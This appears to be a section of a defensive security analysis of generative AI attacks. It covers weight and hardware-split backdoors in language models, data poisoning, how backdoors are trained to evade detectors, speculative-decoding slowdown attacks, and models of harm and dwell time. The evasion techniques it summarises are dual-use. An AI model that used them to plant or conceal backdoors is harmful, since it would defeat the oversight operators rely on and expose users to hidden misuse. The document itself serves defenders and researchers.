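Alhajjar and colleagues find that the most serious vulnerabilities in generative AI are concentrated in training data, context windows and retrieval systems. Outsiders can often reach all three by publishing text or sending a message, so the most serious vulnerabilities don't necessarily require the most access.

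### What changes and what the defender sees

In these cases, the difficulty of detection may depend more on the gap between what the attacker changes and what the defender observes than on the attacker's access. Researchers could test this by keeping the attacker's access the same and changing only what the defender can see.

Publishing a misleading web page takes the same access whether an assistant retrieves the page or a developer trains on it. The operator can find a retrieved page in the record of the prompt that included it. A page used in training is one document among billions, and it won't appear in the records of later conversations.

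Similarly, checking a hash reveals edited neurons that a customer would probably miss, and signatures like those of Luo and colleagues reveal when a relay has replaced commands, which could otherwise go unnoticed. The attacker's access doesn't explain these differences either.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes an even clearer case, in which the attacker splits a backdoor between a model and the hardware that runs it. Without the compromised hardware, the model gives a harmless answer even when the trigger is present. Microsoft's trigger scanner failed to recover the trigger from any of the models tested, because it was designed for backdoors contained entirely in the model. Even a defender who can read every weight therefore needs to examine the hardware as well.

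This explanation is circular if "the gap" just means that the defender can't see a difference, because a large gap then makes an attack hard to detect by definition. To be useful, the explanation has to predict how hard an attack is to detect before anyone runs a detector. A defender can do this by listing what the attack would change and checking whether any existing record covers it.

Access to the part that changed may not be enough to detect an attack. The defender also needs to know what the clean version should look like and have enough computing power to tell the difference. For example, a defender with a cryptographically backdoored model has all the altered weights, but may have no original to compare them with and no practical way to recognise the pattern of changes. Choudhary and colleagues argue that even a detector designed with full knowledge of their attack would have to solve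 a hard mathematical problem.

Access still matters because it determines which parts of the system an attacker can change, including the defender's records. But in these nine cases, the gap predicts detectability better than the attacker's level of access does. This is a judgement about a small set of well-studied attacks, and counting how many fit each explanation would not be a fair statistical test.

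### Attacks that are missing from the evidence

Incident counts include only attacks that somebody discovered, so a low count could mean that an attack is rare or that it is well hidden. Suppose there were 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 weight backdoors last year, and defenders discovered half of the injections but only 1% of the backdoors. The records would contain 500 injections and 10 backdoors, the same as if there had been only 20 backdoors and defenders had found half of them.

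Estimates of dwell time have a similar problem. Researchers can calculate an attack's full dwell time only after someone discovers it, so the longest-running attacks may be missing from the estimates, and the average for known attacks is probably too short.

Some discovered attacks also go unreported. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

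Laboratory experiments avoid these gaps but often give the attacker unrealistic advantages. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), RAND researchers studied attacks meant to hide objects from military AI systems and judged many of them impractical, partly because the attacker would need to know too much about the system. Open-weight models have since made this knowledge easier to get in some cases, because an attacker can study the same weights the victim uses. But *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* warned in 2025 that many academic attacks ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice.

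Other experiments give the defender the advantage. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests a detector for backdoors in small add-on files that modify a model, and assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An informed attacker might spread the changes more thinly across the file. According to the paper, this would probably weaken the backdoor, but the question remains open.

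Attackers who know how a detector works don't always evade it in tests. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes backdoored vision-language models whose training penalised the sign that the paper's detector measured to identify backdoors. At one penalty strength, the detector still caught 97.5% of these models.

Hiding a backdoor from one detector can also make it more visible to another. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that a hardened attack defeated probes of a model's final layer but became more visible to a method that examined how information travelled through the model, though the paper does not claim that this tradeoff is unavoidable. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one language model was trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read internal activity, but a detector that used a different kind of evidence caught it perfectly.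 An attacker who can practise against known detectors therefore has less of an advantage if the defender keeps a different one secret.

Detectors may also fail on backdoors unlike the ones they were designed for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, a detector that looks for changes in how a model refuses harmful requests. BEAT performed poorly on a backdoor that made a model misclassify text, because that backdoor did not involve refusals. The detector for Lazarus edits could have the same weakness.

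Some detection methods transfer to other kinds of backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found internal features that helped identify several kinds of triggered behaviour, including ones not used to develop the detector. The best single feature for each of four models scored between 0.78 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If scores for clean and triggered cases followed bell curves of equal width, a detector using one of these features would catch only about 11% to 23% of triggered cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would be useful as one warning sign among several, but not as the only check.

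### Attacks on speculative decoding

A study of speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster, shows how hiding an attack can make it less effective. A small model, the drafter, proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. The more proposals it accepts, the less work it does per token.

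Suppose the drafter gives token v the probability q(v) and the large model gives it p(v). The standard rule accepts v with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)). Averaged over the drafter's proposals, the chance of acceptance is

Σ min(p(v), q(v)) = 1 − TV(p, q).

This is the same total variation distance that limits detection, but here it measures disagreement between two models. An attacker who increases it makes the system slower and more expensive to run.

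In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) reduced the speed-up from speculative decoding by adding 20 chosen tokens to text that an application would process, such as a news article. The attacker needs the large model's weights to choose the tokens, but then only has to publish the article. The researchers tried the attack on seven forms of speculative decoding across three tasks. One version reduced the speed-up by an average of 12% to 37%, depending on the task.

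In the worst case, the large model's output when summarising news fell from 5.68 to 1.77 tokens per pass, so it needed about 3.2 times as many passes. The summaries' score for overlap with a reference summary also fell, from 24.2 to 9.7, a large drop in quality that users or an automatic check might notice.

Jones and colleagues then tried to make the attack less conspicuous. They chose tokens to maximise

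J − βK,

where J is higher when the large model accepts fewer proposals, K measures how far the added tokens shift its predictions, and β sets the importance of keeping those predictions normal. They tested this on mathematics problems with four forms of speculative decoding. In all but one configuration, increasing β from 0 to 1 recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy, but the attack lost 66% to 95% of its effect on the number of tokens per pass.

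The exception used a separate drafter that read the added tokens itself, so the attacker could confuse the drafter without changing the large model's answer much. The number of tokens per pass fell by 12% to 16% at every value of β. The study tested only one kind of penalty on one task, so it doesn't show that stealth always weakens an attack.

An earlier paper, *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reports much less of a tradeoff. It says its attack removed an average of 48% to 52% of the speed-up while preserving output quality. Its own results cast doubt on whether quality was preserved. In one test, the perplexity of the output rose from 2.5 to 49.2, so the text had become much less natural. The limit on changes to the model's predictions was also loose. For mathematics problems, it allowed the probability of a token the model would normally write to fall by a factor of about 150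 in a typical case.

Some of the timings look wrong too. With one form of speculative decoding, the unattacked model produced 2.51 tokens per pass but supposedly ran 3.39 times as fast as normal. This should be impossible, because checking several proposed tokens takes at least as long as generating one token normally. The number of tokens per pass, which doesn't depend on these timings, fell by an average of 27% to 29%.

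The tradeoff between damage and stealth is probably strongest when the defender already measures the harm. An operator pays for computing time and can record how many tokens the model produces per pass, so an attack that wastes more computing time leaves a stronger signal. A backdoor that leaks a password can do serious damage without affecting either measurement.

### A frequent short attack and a rare long one

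A simple estimate of an attack's expected yearly harm is

attempts × success rate × harm per day × dwell time.

The table compares two attacks on one company, using invented numbers.

| | Email injection | Altered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 2 |
| Success rate | 1% | 10% |
| Harm per day | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Dwell time | 1 day | 200 days |
| Expected harm a year | $100,000 | $400,000 |

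The estimate that the altered checkpoint is four times as harmful depends heavily on its dwell time. If the company compared the model's hash with a trusted reference every week, the dwell time would be at most seven days and the expected harm at most $14,000. The ranking reverses if the dwell time is below 50 days. Dwell time is the least certain number in the table, because nobody has good data on how long altered checkpoints go unnoticed.

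The number of attempts is uncertain too. Banerjee and Aarne expect few criminals to attack models this way for money, because ransomware and data theft pay better. If the company faced fewer than one attempt every two years, the email attacks would again be more harmful.

The estimate also assumes that a backdoor does harm every day. If its trigger appeared on only 20 of the 200 days, the expected harm would be $40,000. Suppose instead that each activation does harm h and has a probability c of leading to discovery, and that nobody could discover the backdoor any other way. The average number of activations up to and including the one that exposes it is 1/c, so the expected total harm is

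h/c,

however often the trigger appears. A rarer trigger makes the backdoor last longer without increasing the total harm. It can even reduce the harm if the company replaces the model before anyone discovers the backdoor. Rare triggers help an attacker get past tests before deployment, but a long dwell time afterwards doesn't by itself mean that an attack was very harmful.

An average can also hide how uneven the harm is. In the original example, the email attacks succeed about 100 times a year and cost $1,000 each time. The checkpoint attack fails in about four years out of five, but each success costs $2 million. A small company might be able to budget for the email attacks but go bankrupt after one successful checkpoint attack.

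The formula leaves out the cost of repairs after discovery, which could be large. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional case in which a poisoned coding agent goes unnoticed for nine months. Even after stopping the agent, companies have to treat all the code written or updated during that time as suspect.

### RAND's ratings of difficulty and consequence

Hodgson and colleagues rate an attack's difficulty and consequences separately rather than combining them into one number. They rate model manipulation as moderate in difficulty and high in consequences.

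RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) rates attacks by difficulty. Low-difficulty attacks need little skill and use tools that are easy to get. Moderate-difficulty attacks may need technical expertise, many queries or some knowledge of the model. High-difficulty attacks need advanced skills, specialised tools and deep access, such as access to the weights.

By that last criterion, altering a model's weights should probably be rated highly difficult, but RAND's lower rating makes sense because public repositories have made deep access much easier to get.

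The consequence scale partly accounts for dwell time, because its highest level includes persistent misuse of a model. But neither scale directly measures detectability, so a reader who looks only at the ratings would miss RAND's warning that model manipulation can be hard to detect.

Combining the ratings would hide even more. Suppose a company scored low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, then multiplied an attack's consequence by its ease (4 minus its difficulty). Model manipulation would score 3 × 2 = 6, and an easy attack with moderate consequences would score 2 × 3 = 6. But the company might need to prepare for a rare disaster in the first case and frequent smaller losses in the second. The calculation also treats the step from low to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to high, which RAND's criteria do not establish.

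Even the separate ratings may not show important differences within a category. For example, adding random noise to the weights and editing seven neurons both count as model manipulation, but the noise is much easier to notice.
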